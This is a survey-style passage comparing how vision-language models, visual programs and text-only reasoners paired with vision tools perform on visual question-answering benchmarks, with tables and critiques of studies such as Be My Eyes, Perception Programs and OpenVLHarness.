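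All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier. Replacing BLIP-2 with a better VLM improves both the baseline and the programs that call the VLM, so Wu and colleagues describe visual programs and end-to-end models as complementary. The outcome also depends on the type of question. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) reports 93.8% for its program-writing system on questions about sets of objects, compared with 38.6% for the best end-to-end baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. ViperGPT and VisProg also scored far below the new system. Questions about sets suit code, which can filter and count exactly, so this result doesn't contradict the Brown findings on OK-VQA.

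### Controls for a fair comparison

The most basic control is to run the strongest module alone, with the same settings it has inside the larger system. The module and the larger system should also get the same amount of tuning. If one has example programs written for a benchmark, the other should have worked examples from it too. Both should get the same help matching their answers to the options, because that help gives a system an advantage.

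A no-image baseline should use the same language model as the full system. Stanic and colleagues did this on NExT-QA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about videos. Their language model scored 53.3% from the questions and options alone, and the full system scored 61.0%. Newer models can also answer many questions without the video. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 58% and 64% on three video benchmarks with no visual input. Some models refused to answer without the video but did so after slight changes to the prompt.

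Looking at the answers models give without images also helps. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from 13 tasks and found that many of the remaining scores came from models repeating an answer that happened to be common. A benchmark with a low baseline, such as the one in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, avoids much of this problem.

Researchers should count crashes and fallback answers separately. Stanic and colleagues also recommend reporting exact model versions and repeating each test with several random seeds. The Brown study reports one score per setting, which is a weakness when the differences are only a point or two.

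Even a well-controlled average can hide what the programs do. Let $S$ be the questions that the VLM answers correctly by itself and $W$ the ones it gets wrong. The difference in accuracy between the program system and the VLM is then

$$P(W)\,P(\text{program right} \mid W) - P(S)\,P(\text{program wrong} \mid S).$$

The first term is the share of answers that the programs fix, and the second is the share that they break. A difference of −1 point could mean that they fix 3 answers in every 100 and break 4, or that they fix 20 and break 21. In the second case, a method for choosing when to trust the program would be very valuable. Systems can differ widely in which questions they answer correctly. When Schwenk and colleagues compared six systems on A-OKVQA, the best one scored 40.7%, but picking the best of the six answers to each question would have scored 56.9%.

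Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, apply the same accounting to VLMs that can enlarge part of an image with a tool. They test each model with and without the tool, and divide both terms according to whether the model used it. Most of the improvement from training with the tool remained when the tool was unavailable. The training mainly reduced the number of correct answers that the tool spoiled, and did little to help the models use it to correct their mistakes.

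## Be My Eyes, 2025: a text-only reasoner that questions a small vision model

*Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the two-model conversation that Khandelwal and colleagues tested in 2023, but with much stronger models and a vision model trained for its role. This vision model, the perceiver, is a small VLM, in most tests Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The reasoner is a large language model that receives only text, such as DeepSeek-R1, which cannot take images as input. Only the perceiver needs training, so developers can replace the reasoner when a better one appears.

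### How the conversation works

At the start, only the perceiver has the image, the question and the answer options, and its instructions explain that the reasoner has none of these. The reasoner's opening message asks for the exact question, the options and a detailed description of the image. The two models then exchange messages for up to five turns while the reasoner asks for details and works towards a solution. The perceiver writes the final answer.

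The first description takes the question into account, but the reasoner relies on the perceiver to copy the question correctly, and the weaker of the two models makes the final decision.

A follow-up question helps in this invented example. A chart shows monthly temperature as a line and rainfall as bars, each with its own scale, and the question is how much rain fell in the wettest month. The perceiver's description covers both quantities and gives the height of the tallest bar, July's, as 24. It includes only one scale, so the reasoner sends a question about which axis the bars use. The perceiver's reply places rainfall on the right-hand axis, in millimetres, where the July bar reaches 120, so the answer changes from 24 to 120 mm.

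In another invented case, a bar chart shows that three shops, A, B and C, made profits of £100,000, £80,000 and £60,000 last year. According to a small note under the chart, Shop C opened in July. The question is which shop earned the most per month. The perceiver reports the bars correctly but leaves out the note, so the reasoner divides each profit by twelve and picks Shop A, at about £8,300 a month. The right answer is Shop C, which earned £10,000 a month over six months. The description looks complete, so the reasoner has no reason to ask for more. A routine question about footnotes would have revealed the note, but no list of routine questions can cover everything an image might contain.

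### Training the perceiver

Untrained VLMs sometimes forgot their role in the conversation or missed relevant details. To produce training examples, Huang and colleagues took images from CoSyn-400K, a collection of computer-generated charts, diagrams and other figures. They had GPT-4o write questions that need the image, then answer each one in three ways: from the text alone, from the text and image, and through a conversation where it played both perceiver and reasoner.

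The researchers treated the answer from the text and image as correct. They gave GPT-4o up to eight attempts to reach the same answer through a conversation, and kept one successful conversation per question. They dropped questions that GPT-4o could answer without the image or that no conversation solved, which left 12,145 questions. The perceiver learned to reproduce GPT-4o's side of these conversations, including the first description, the later replies and the final answer.

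This selection excluded failed conversations. According to Huang and colleagues, conversations usually failed because the visual information was too complex or abstract to put into words. The perceiver was therefore not trained on the images least suited to this design. GPT-4o's mistakes could also enter the training data, since its reading of the image determined which conversations counted as successful.

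### The results

The main tests used MMMU, MMMU-Pro and two sets of mathematical questions with images, MathVista and MathVision. MathVision's questions come from competitions. The reasoners were DeepSeek-R1 and a text-only GPT-4o, which the paper labels GPT-4.

| System | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the image | 54.0 | 39.8 | 65.1 | 27.4 |
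| DeepSeek-R1 without the image | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the perceiver | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o without the image | 48.9 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o, text only, with the perceiver | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o with the image | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |

On MMMU-Pro, the perceiver raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 20.4 points to 57.2, far above the perceiver's own 39.8 and about level with GPT-4o's 56.7. With a different perceiver, InternVL3-8B, DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o on all four benchmarks.

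One MMMU-Pro question asks for the family of a plant in a botanical drawing. Working alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified long, narrow leaves and answered that the plant was a grass. As the perceiver, it described the same leaves and added that the plant probably grew in or near water. The text-only GPT-4o used that hint to correctly choose sedges over grasses.

For the medical questions in MMMU and MMMU-Pro, the perceiver was Lingshu-7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Huang and colleagues trained it on the same charts and diagrams, with no extra medical data. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 56.0 to 76.7 on the MMMU questions and from 36.0 to 58.7 on the MMMU-Pro questions, just below GPT-4o's 78.0 and 59.1.

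### What the extra turns add

Huang and colleagues tested the parts of the system with the text-only GPT-4o as the reasoner:

| Setting | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained perceiver, several turns | 62.7 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 30.6 |
| Trained perceiver, one turn | 64.0 | 48.3 | 67.2 | 31.0 |
| Trained perceiver, several turns | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |

Using several turns instead of a single description added only 0.6 to 1.8 points. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the full system scored 19.4 points more than GPT-4o without the image, and a single description provided 18.1 of those points. On these questions, most of the benefit comes from a good question-aware description, much as in *Prism*. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the extra turns, because the reasoner gives the final answer in the one-turn version and the perceiver gives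 it in the full system.

Training the perceiver added 2.0 points on average. Huang and colleagues argue that the training mainly taught it to cooperate, because the trained perceiver did little better when it answered alone. The results on MMMU and MathVision fit that explanation. On MathVista, however, the perceiver alone improved by 2.6 points and the full system by 3.2, so better perception or reasoning could explain most of the gain there.

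### How much the comparison with GPT-4o proves

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and had released GPT-6 by late 2026, so matching GPT-4o is weak evidence of how the design compares with current end-to-end models.

The comparison with GPT-4o also doesn't separate better reasoning from better use of the image. On MathVision, DeepSeek-R1 without images scored 42.6, which was 6.2 points above GPT-4o with them and about half of the pair's final lead of 12.1 points. On MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone came within half a point of GPT-4o, so the pair added a stronger reasoner to a perceiver that was already about as good as GPT-4o on that test. On MMMU, DeepSeek-R1 without images did slightly better than the 7B VLM with them, which suggests that those questions depend heavily on knowledge.

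A fairer comparison would be with a version of DeepSeek-R1 that had its own vision, but Huang and colleagues had no such model. The GPT-4o rows are the closest substitute, since they compare GPT-4o using its own vision with GPT-4o using a perceiver. Switching to the perceiver lowered its score by 3.7 points on MMMU, 6.8 on MMMU-Pro and 3.6 on MathVision, and raised it by 2.7 on MathVista. This is good evidence that a 7B perceiver can replace most, but not all, of a large model's vision on such questions.

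These benchmarks favour the design, because many of their questions combine specialist knowledge with diagrams that a few sentences can describe. *SeeingEye* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with smaller models. Its 3B VLM can use tools to crop the image or read its text, and it writes a structured description for Qwen3-8B. This text-only reasoner can send back requests for missing details. In one example, the question is about an animal on a poster, but the first description mentions only a church. The VLM divides the image into a grid, describes the part that contains the poster, and finds a dove.

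The pair scored 12.5 points higher than the 3B VLM alone on MMMU and 18.8 higher on the standard version of MMMU-Pro, but only 0.7 higher on OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images. A stronger reasoner evidently helped much less when the difficulty was in perceiving the image. The MMMU-Pro gain may be inflated by low baselines. Zhang and colleagues report 23.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on that benchmark, while Huang and colleagues report 39.8 for the same model.

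### Short questions about everyday photographs

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, divided the information the other way round. In their system, VISTA, only the reasoner receives the question. The VLM answers short factual queries, such as whether a mug is red or how many cups are on a table, and refuses anything that needs interpretation.

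The purpose is to avoid misleading cues. When asked whether some men were assembling parts of a building, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own answered "yes" because of the scaffolding and their clothes. VISTA's reasoner asked what the men were doing and correctly answered "no".

Ye and colleagues tested this on SpuriVerse, a set of questions with misleading cues, and on everyday questions from SeedBench. They trained the reasoner, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding it for correct answers to 641 questions.

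| System | SpuriVerse | SeedBench sample |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering directly | 37.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning step by step | 47.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same kind of training | 44.5% | 78.0% |
| VISTA, untrained reasoner | 46.3% | 68.9% |
| VISTA, trained reasoner | 53.8% | 76.4% |

Before training, VISTA did no better on misleading images than the VLM reasoning step by step, and on ordinary images it scored 6.4 points below the VLM's direct answers. Training closed that gap and gave VISTA a clear lead on SpuriVerse. Limiting communication between the models seems to help only after the reasoner has been trained to question the vision model.

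Ye and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a narrow channel reduces overfitting. If the reasoner asks at most $T$ queries and $\Sigma_\perp$ is the set of possible replies, including a refusal, then the expected difference between the training loss $\hat{L}$ and the true loss $L$ satisfies

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\hat{L} - L]\right| \le \sqrt{2\,T \log|\Sigma_\perp|}.$$

But this bound is too loose to be useful. The losses lie between 0 and 1, so they can never differ by more than 1, and even one query with two possible replies gives a bound of $\sqrt{2 \log 2} \approx 1.18$. The case for the design therefore depends on the experiments.

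VISTA's tests leave out charts and mathematics. Reading a slope from a curve, for example, requires looking at the whole shape, which is hard to split into short facts. *Be My Eyes* can handle more of these questions because its perceiver has information about what the reasoner needs and can write long responses.

### Image-reading add-ons in 2026

By 2026, several providers were offering programmers a simpler version of this design. When a text-only coding model needs information from a screenshot, it calls a VLM, which returns text. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, supplies the VLM through a server that connects to coding programs such as Claude Code. Its documentation for the *Vision MCP Server* lists eight tools, including ones that read text from a screenshot, diagnose an error message, interpret a chart and compare two images of an interface, and a general tool for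 everything else.

In September 2025, the *Vision MCP Server* used GLM-4.5V, and by late 2026 it used GLM-5.3-Flash. The text-only model is limited by the VLM it is paired with. In November 2026, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 55.8% on a set of vision tests by the computer-vision company Roboflow and ranked 54th of 73 models. The leader, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 91.0%.

Alibaba's cloud service has a similar arrangement. Qwen Cloud's *Add visual understanding capabilities* explains how to give the text-only models GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5 a skill, which is a short file of instructions, that passes images to Qwen3.5-Plus. The page advises people who often work with images to switch to a model that accepts them directly. A free alternative, *mcp-glm-ocr*, has three tools for extracting text, describing an image, and answering a question that the text-only model writes.

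In these add-ons, the text-only model receives the user's request, generates the questions for the VLM, and writes the final answer. Unlike the *Be My Eyes* perceiver, the VLM has not been trained for this conversation. If a user asks why a web page looks wrong and the coding model requests only the text on the screenshot, the reply won't show that one button covers another.

### Which leading open models still take only text

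Some of the strongest open-weight models still need a separate vision model to handle images. Z.ai describes *GLM-5.3* in its model card as the most capable open-weight model for coding, and the research firm SemiAnalysis, citing Z.ai's documentation, lists it as text-only. In the card's results, Kimi K3 scores slightly higher on some coding tests, but GLM-5.3 is clearly among the leaders.

Other developers have been adding vision. DeepSeek introduced an experimental version of V4-Flash with image input in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026). Its September successor, V4.1-Flash, accepts both images and text, according to a copy of the model card in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Z.ai itself makes models that accept images, including GLM-5.3-Flash.

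One argument for keeping vision separate is that training on images might make a model worse at text tasks. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), Z.ai's report on an earlier model with built-in vision, found little sign of this. Compared with GLM-5-Turbo, the text-only model it was built on, GLM-5V-Turbo gained 2.3 points on backend coding and 3.3 on exploring code repositories, and lost 1.0 on frontend coding. In the report, Z.ai argues for building perception into the model instead of adding it on, but also offers GLM-5V-Turbo as an external tool for other agents.

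### Comparisons with built-in vision

DeepSeek's experimental vision model can be compared with a closely related text-only version. On ApexBench, a test of professional tasks, the vision model scored 36.5 and the text-only version, which did not use the images, scored 26.2, according to Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp*, a copy of DeepSeek's model card. On Agents' Last Exam, they scored 27.3 and 25.2. Some of the improvement may come from additional training, since the vision model also did better on most text-only tests. The text-only version had no perceiver, so the results don't show how much a perceiver would have raised its scores.

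In *Vision-as-a-Tool*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired GLM-5.2, a text-only model, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as its perceiver. GLM-5.2 had to write code that reproduced an image as a web page, a vector drawing or a 3D object. It could ask Gemini to describe the whole image, locate something, inspect a detail, check a statement, or compare the target with the current result. The scores below measure how similar the result is to the target according to DINOv2, an image encoder, and higher is better.

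| Coding model | Source of vision | Web pages | Vector drawings | 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.895 | 0.866 | 0.662 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Its own | 0.717 | 0.722 | 0.534 |
| GPT-5.5 | Its own | 0.888 | 0.852 | 0.662 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Its own | 0.902 | 0.897 | 0.759 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Its own and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.819 |

GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.5 and much better than Claude Opus 4.8, so a text-only model can compete on tasks that are visual throughout. But it had a strong perceiver, and models with their own vision also improved with the same help. GLM-5.2 was tested on a random half of the 100 cases per task, so small differences are unreliable. The task also suits a text-only model better than answering a single question does, because the model can keep comparing its work with the target and correct what it missed.

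The form of the questions mattered too. On 3D objects, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.705 with its own vision, 0.748 when it could also ask Gemini free-form questions, and 0.812 with the five set actions. This suggests that fixed requests, such as comparing two images, can reveal problems that a model's own questions would miss. A text-only model might benefit by a different amount, since GPT-5.6 Sol can see the images itself.

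How much performance a model loses without any perceiver depends heavily on the kind of image. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, tested Gemini 4 Carbon on 200 professional tasks with files such as blueprints, maps and X-rays. They removed its tool for viewing images but kept its text readers and its ability to write image-analysis code. Its score on the harder criteria fell by 5.9 points. On GDPval, an older test of professional work, removing the tool made no difference because the important information was in text and spreadsheets.

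Gemini 4 Carbon partly made up for the missing tool by turning images into patterns of text characters and measuring drawings with code. This recovered the main shapes in clean technical drawings in some runs, but took much more computation. The method failed in case studies with photographs and medical images, and scores dropped by 34 to 72 points.

Screens fall in between, since they contain a lot of text but also icons and layout. In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026), a phone agent that received only the screen's text could not find the red button for ending a call, while one that also had screenshots could. *VISUALSKILL* (2026) compared written guides for computer-using agents with guides that included pictures. An agent with only the written guide read that "Save" was at the bottom of a dialog, but it clicked the title bar and closed the application. For short tasks with every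 step spelled out, the pictures made little difference.

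## Perception Programs, 2026: the same tool output as a picture and as text

A model can receive exactly the evidence it needs from a tool and still give the wrong answer. For example, if the question is which of five marked points in a photograph is nearest, a depth estimator's map contains the answer. But systems often pass the map to a VLM as a second picture, so the VLM has to work out what the colours mean and find the five points in it.

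*Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (Janjua, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs make better use of tool output when they receive it as text. The text, called a Perception Program, is a structured list of what the tool found and where, with no code to run. The method needs no training.

### Six tasks and three conditions

The researchers took six kinds of task from BLINK and paired each with a suitable tool. For relative depth, they used HardBLINK, a harder version with three to five marked points per image, from *Perception Tokens Enhance Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Bigverdi, Luo and colleagues, 2024).

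| Task | Question | Tool | What the text lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-view reasoning | Did the camera move left or right between two frames? | RAFT, which estimates how each pixel moved (optical flow) | "Left" or "right" for each cell of a grid |
| Relative depth | Which marked point is nearest? | Depth Anything, a depth estimator | A range of depths for each cell, and which cells are in front of their neighbours |
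| Visual correspondence | Which point in the second image is the same spot as the reference point in the first? | LoFTR, which matches points between images | Coordinates of matched points |
| Jigsaw | Which of two pieces completes the image? | Three measures of how well edges match | A similarity score for two edges of each piece |
| Object localization | Which of two boxes fits the object better? | LLMDet, an open-vocabulary detector | Boxes, labels and confidence scores |
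| Semantic correspondence | Which of four points marks the matching part of a similar object? | DIFT, which compares image features | A similarity score for each point |

Each model answered the questions with the original images alone, with the raw tool output added as a picture, and with that output rewritten as text. All three conditions included the original images, so they test VLMs rather than text-only models.

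### Turning a depth map into text

The values in the depth map run from 0 to 1, and here a larger number means nearer. The method divides the map into a grid. For each cell it records the location of the centre, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in both directions, and the smallest and largest depth in the cell. It then compares the mean depths $\mu$ of cells that share an edge. Cell $a$ is "in front of" cell $b$ if

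$$\mu_a > \mu_b + \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a small margin that keeps out trivial differences.

Take an invented map of 4 by 4 pixels, divided into a 2 by 2 grid:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.10, 0.14, 0.12, 0.16 (mean 0.13) | 0.12, 0.18, 0.14, 0.20 (mean 0.16) |
| **Bottom** | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 (mean 0.55) | 0.20, 0.30, 0.80, 0.90 (mean 0.55) |

With a margin of 0.05, the text would read roughly like this:

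```
cell 1: location (250, 250), depth 0.10 to 0.16
cell 2: location (750, 250), depth 0.12 to 0.20
cell 3: location (250, 750), depth 0.40 to 0.70
cell 4: location (750, 750), depth 0.20 to 0.90
cell 3 in front of cell 1
cell 4 in front of cell 2
```

The top two cells differ by only 0.03, so the method lists no relation between them. It also doesn't compare diagonal neighbours. A second list gives the coordinates of the marked points, so the model can look up the cell that contains each one. If point A is in cell 1 and point B is in cell 3, B must be nearer, because the cells' ranges don't overlap. If the points are in cells 3 and 4, the text doesn't show which is nearer. A finer grid narrows the ranges but lengthens the text, and a 16 by 16 grid has 256 cells.

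### The results

The table gives accuracy in percent for the two larger models, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

| Task | GPT-5 Mini, images | With raw output | With text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | With raw output | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-view reasoning | 41.35 | 45.11 | 86.47 | 48.12 | 33.83 | 63.91 |
| Relative depth | 52.42 | 65.05 | 81.45 | 57.79 | 61.83 | 77.68 |
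| Visual correspondence | 76.74 | 75.58 | 94.19 | 91.86 | 91.86 | 96.51 |
| Jigsaw | 76.00 | 66.00 | 91.33 | 78.00 | 88.00 | 96.67 |
| Object localization | 58.20 | 59.02 | 93.44 | 70.49 | 57.38 | 77.05 |
| Semantic correspondence | 53.24 | 53.24 | 64.03 | 64.03 | 66.19 | 74.10 |

On average across the six tasks, the raw output raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy by 1 point and lowered Gemini's by about 2. The text version raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy by 25 points and Gemini's by 13.

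Gemini scored 33.83 on multi-view reasoning, a two-option task where guessing would score about 50. A score that far below chance suggests that Gemini got a direction from the flow picture but often reported the opposite one. Flow direction and camera direction are easy to confuse, since the scene shifts right in the frame when a camera turns left. Two open models with about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, were given a worked example in which rightward flow meant that the camera had moved right. With the tool output as text, they scored 93.98 and 94.73, well above both larger models, which had no example. Some of Gemini's errors may therefore come from not having been told the convention, which a sentence in the prompt could explain.

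Explaining the colours was not always enough. In one case, the instructions linked cool colours to leftward motion, and Qwen3VL-4B described the flow picture as mostly blue, but it still answered "right" after using nearly all of its 8,192-token budget.

The model also needs some ability to use the text. On relative depth, the text raised InternVL3.5-4B's accuracy from 40.59% to 69.89%, but raised the 2-billion-parameter version's only from 29.57% to 32.25%, not far above the 26% expected from guessing.

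### Writing out what a picture shows

To find out how much of a depth map GPT-5 Mini could read, Janjua and colleagues gave it five maps with their text versions, then a sixth map with the depth ranges blanked out of the text. It had to fill them in. They compared the resulting order of the cells with the true order using Kendall's $\tau$ (unrelated to the margin above), which in its simplest form is

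$$\frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Agreement was reasonable on a 3 by 3 grid but fell quickly towards 0 on finer grids. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the five-point questions rose with finer grids when the text came from the real map, but stayed at about 50% for every grid size when the model answered from its own reconstructions.

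A similar test used pairs of images with lines drawn between matching points. GPT-5 Mini received the points' coordinates in the first image and had to follow the lines to give the matching coordinates in the second. It often copied the coordinates from the first image instead.

These tests require more than the benchmark does. Filling in 256 ranges correctly is hard even for a model that can tell which of two spots on a map is nearer. The raw map did help GPT-5 Mini on relative depth, where it gained 12.6 points. Older models gained less. In 2024, Bigverdi and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the depth maps for the same kind of question, and its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 57.2% when there were three points to compare but fell from 32.2% to 26.6% when there were five.

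Text output also helped in an existing agent, Visual Sketchpad (2024), in which a model writes code to call vision tools and receives pictures back. Janjua and colleagues ran it with GPT-5 Mini, converted the output of its depth estimator and detector into text, and added a tool that returns the coordinates of the marked points. On relative depth, average accuracy rose from 63.71% to 81.45%, the same as GPT-5 Mini's average when it read the text without any agent. On object localization, it rose to 80.33%; the paper gives two different baselines for this task, 60.43% and 67.21%.

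### How much the tools had already solved

Janjua and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that having to interpret pixels hinders the model's reasoning, and that structured text removes the difficulty. That may be right, but rewriting the tool output as text also condenses it. For multi-view reasoning, the rewriting averages the flow in each cell and reduces it to "left" or "right". Those are also the two possible answers to the question, so a program could answer it by counting the words.

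In the jigsaw task, the raw and text conditions gave the model different information. In the raw condition, the model received two pictures, each with one of the pieces pasted into the gap, and had to judge which looked right. In the text condition, it received numerical scores for how well each piece's edges matched. Choosing the piece with the higher scores takes very little reasoning. The text for semantic correspondence was similar, with one score for each of the four points.

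A useful check is how well the evidence does with no language model at all:

| Task | Method without a language model | Its accuracy | GPT-5 Mini with text | Gemini 2.5 Pro with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | Read a compressed Depth Anything map at each point | 94–97% | 81.45% | 77.68% |
| Semantic correspondence | Use DIFT alone | 71.22% | 64.03% | 74.10% |
| Visual correspondence | Choose the point with the closest coordinates, ignoring the images | 85% | 94.19% | 96.51% |

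The depth figures come from Bigverdi and colleagues, who compressed each map into 100 symbols before a program read it. GPT-5 Mini's 81.45% is a large improvement on its own 52.42%, but it still lost more than 10 points of the accuracy available from the tool's output. The tool also had an unusual advantage, because it used the same estimator, Depth Anything, that Bigverdi and colleagues had used to place HardBLINK's points. They call Depth Anything's maps the ground truth, so giving the model the tool's output came close to giving it the answers.

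The DIFT figure is from Fu and colleagues, who ran specialist tools on BLINK in 2024. GPT-5 Mini scored 7 points below that figure, even though the text it was given listed DIFT's similarity scores. The two groups may have set up DIFT differently, but the language model does not seem to have added anything. Gemini's 3-point lead is about four questions.

The last row is a baseline that Janjua and colleagues describe in their appendix. It works because the camera barely moves between most pairs of images, so the matching point is usually in almost the same place. The text condition includes the coordinates of the marked points, and on this task those coordinates alone are enough to score 85%. With the full text, Qwen3VL-4B scored 88.37% and InternVL3.5-4B scored 86.04%, so the matches from LoFTR may have contributed little. Testing the models with the coordinates but no tool output would have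 shown how much the matches contributed.

The experiment gives good evidence that these models make poor use of tool output when it comes as a picture, but much weaker evidence that they reason better over text, because most of the tasks left little reasoning to do once the tool output was in text. Janjua and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with an obvious tool to isolate the effect of the representation, and they leave general VQA and the choice of tools to later work. A full system such as OpenVLHarness (2026) has to handle both. For example, a grid of depth ranges would not be enough to answer "How many black cats are on the sofa?", because it would not show which cells contain a cat.

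### Numbers, sentences and maps from above

Vo, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown*, compared several ways to give the same estimated depths to Qwen3-VL-8B. Their preferred method averages the depth inside the box around each object in the question, then adds one sentence to the prompt, such as "the chair appears closer than the table". The boxes came from the benchmarks, EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which both have questions about the distance of objects.

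| What the model received | EmbSpatial | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 69.3% | 92.8% |
| Photograph and depth map | 69.4% | 92.1% |
| Photograph and a depth number for each object, as text | 53.8% | 83.9% |
| Photograph and one sentence with the relation | 73.9% | 93.7% |

Depth numbers in text did far more harm than the picture. Having software make the comparison and state the result in a sentence did help. This fits the doubts about Perception Programs, although GPT-5 Mini, a stronger model with a reasoning mode, evidently could use ranges of numbers.

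Pictures can also work. When Vo and colleagues replaced indoor photographs with depth maps from a sensor, accuracy at comparing two regions rose from 75.5% to 89.8%. Maps from a depth estimator lowered accuracy on benchmarks about particular points and objects, where a small error can reverse the depth order. The model may also have had trouble identifying the objects without the photograph.

Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, tested newer models on true-or-false statements about computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones. One statement is that a cube would fit through the gap between two other objects. In the image the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, but the cube is closer to the camera. On the ground, the gap measures 1.85 units and the cube 1.12, so it fits. The table shows accuracy at low reasoning effort on 600 statements:

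| What the model received | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 86% | 78% | 82% |
| Image and depth map | 87% | 79% | 80% |
| Image and each object's depth, as text | 89% | 89% | 84% |
| Image and a map of the scene from above | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Image and ground coordinates, as text | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Ground coordinates as text, no image | 96% | 92% | 93% |

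All three models did better with depths as text than with the depth map, but only GPT-5.5 gained much. The map from above, also a picture, did better than the depths in text. It shows the gap and the cube at their true relative sizes, so the model doesn't have to correct for distance. For these models, how much of the geometry was already worked out mattered more than whether the input was a picture or text.

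The last row is the most relevant to text-only models. When the coordinates were available, removing the image lowered scores by at most 2 points. However, those coordinates were exact because they came from the program that drew the scenes.

The models tended to use even exact numbers as given. Dan supplied the pixel where each object touches the ground and a precise angle-based rule for when one object is between two others. GPT-5.5 applied the rule to angles in the flat image instead of on the ground, and its answers matched the flat-image result on 99.2% of the statements.

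### When the tool is wrong

A Perception Program passes on the tool's errors unchanged. If a depth estimator mistakes a mirror for an opening into another room, the text will list the mirror as far away, with the same precision as everything else. Janjua and colleagues observed that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro often checked the text against other evidence, but they did not measure how often these checks caught a mistake.

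Vo and colleagues found that 17.6% of their one-sentence hints on CV-Bench were wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 84.4% of the questions with wrong hints correctly, 5.7 points fewer than without a hint. On BLINK's original two-point depth questions, only 58% of the hints were right, and the model's accuracy fell from 80.7% without hints to about 58% with them. The software that turned the depth map into a sentence probably measured the depth inaccurately around the small point markers. The map itself was probably not at fault, since Fu and colleagues had scored 97.58% on this task with an earlier version of the same depth estimator.

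## OpenVLHarness, 2026: GPT-6 and open models with detectors, depth and code

Janjua and colleagues picked a suitable tool for each task in their tests of Perception Programs. In a general system, the model has to pick the tools. ViperGPT and VisProg already worked this way, but their language models wrote the whole program before any tool had run. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Sketchpad*, replaced the finished program with a loop for models that can see. At each step, the model writes a short plan and some code that calls a tool, then looks at the result before planning the next step. If $c_t$ is everything in the conversation so far, $p_t$ the plan, $a_t$ the code and $o_{t+1}$ the result, the model continues from

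$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, p_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

The conversation starts with both the question and the image. For "How many black cats are on the sofa?", a detector would return the photograph with four numbered boxes drawn on it. The model could recognize that one of the boxed cats is on the rug and exclude it from the count. The first visual program for this question failed to exclude that cat.

Visual Sketchpad raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 14.3 points to 80.3% on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B now scores 83.2% on V\* without tools. The paper's October 2026 tests of its own system give a better idea of what tools still add.

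### Nine tools and a shared memory

OpenVLHarness gives a VLM nine tools and up to 15 rounds of tool calls per question, and the VLM needs no extra training.

| Tool | What runs it | What the VLM receives |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Built-in code | A crop of the image |
| Visual grounding | SAM 3, an open-vocabulary detector that also outlines objects | The image with numbered outlines, and the boxes as text |
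| Text reader | PaddleOCR-VL | The text in the image |
| Depth estimation | Depth Anything 3 or VGGT | A coloured depth map |
| Camera trajectory | Depth Anything 3 or VGGT | A description of how the camera moved between images, and a map of its positions |
| Text search, image search, web page reader | Online services | Summaries with links |
| Python coding agent | A fresh session of the same VLM | The output of a program |

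The perception tools also store data in a memory that lasts until the VLM answers. For example, the VLM gets a coloured picture of a depth map, while the map's numbers stay outside the conversation under a name such as `depth_result`. After each call, a message lists the names of everything in memory. When the VLM needs a calculation, it describes the goal in ordinary language, and the coding agent writes a program that can use the stored masks and arrays directly.

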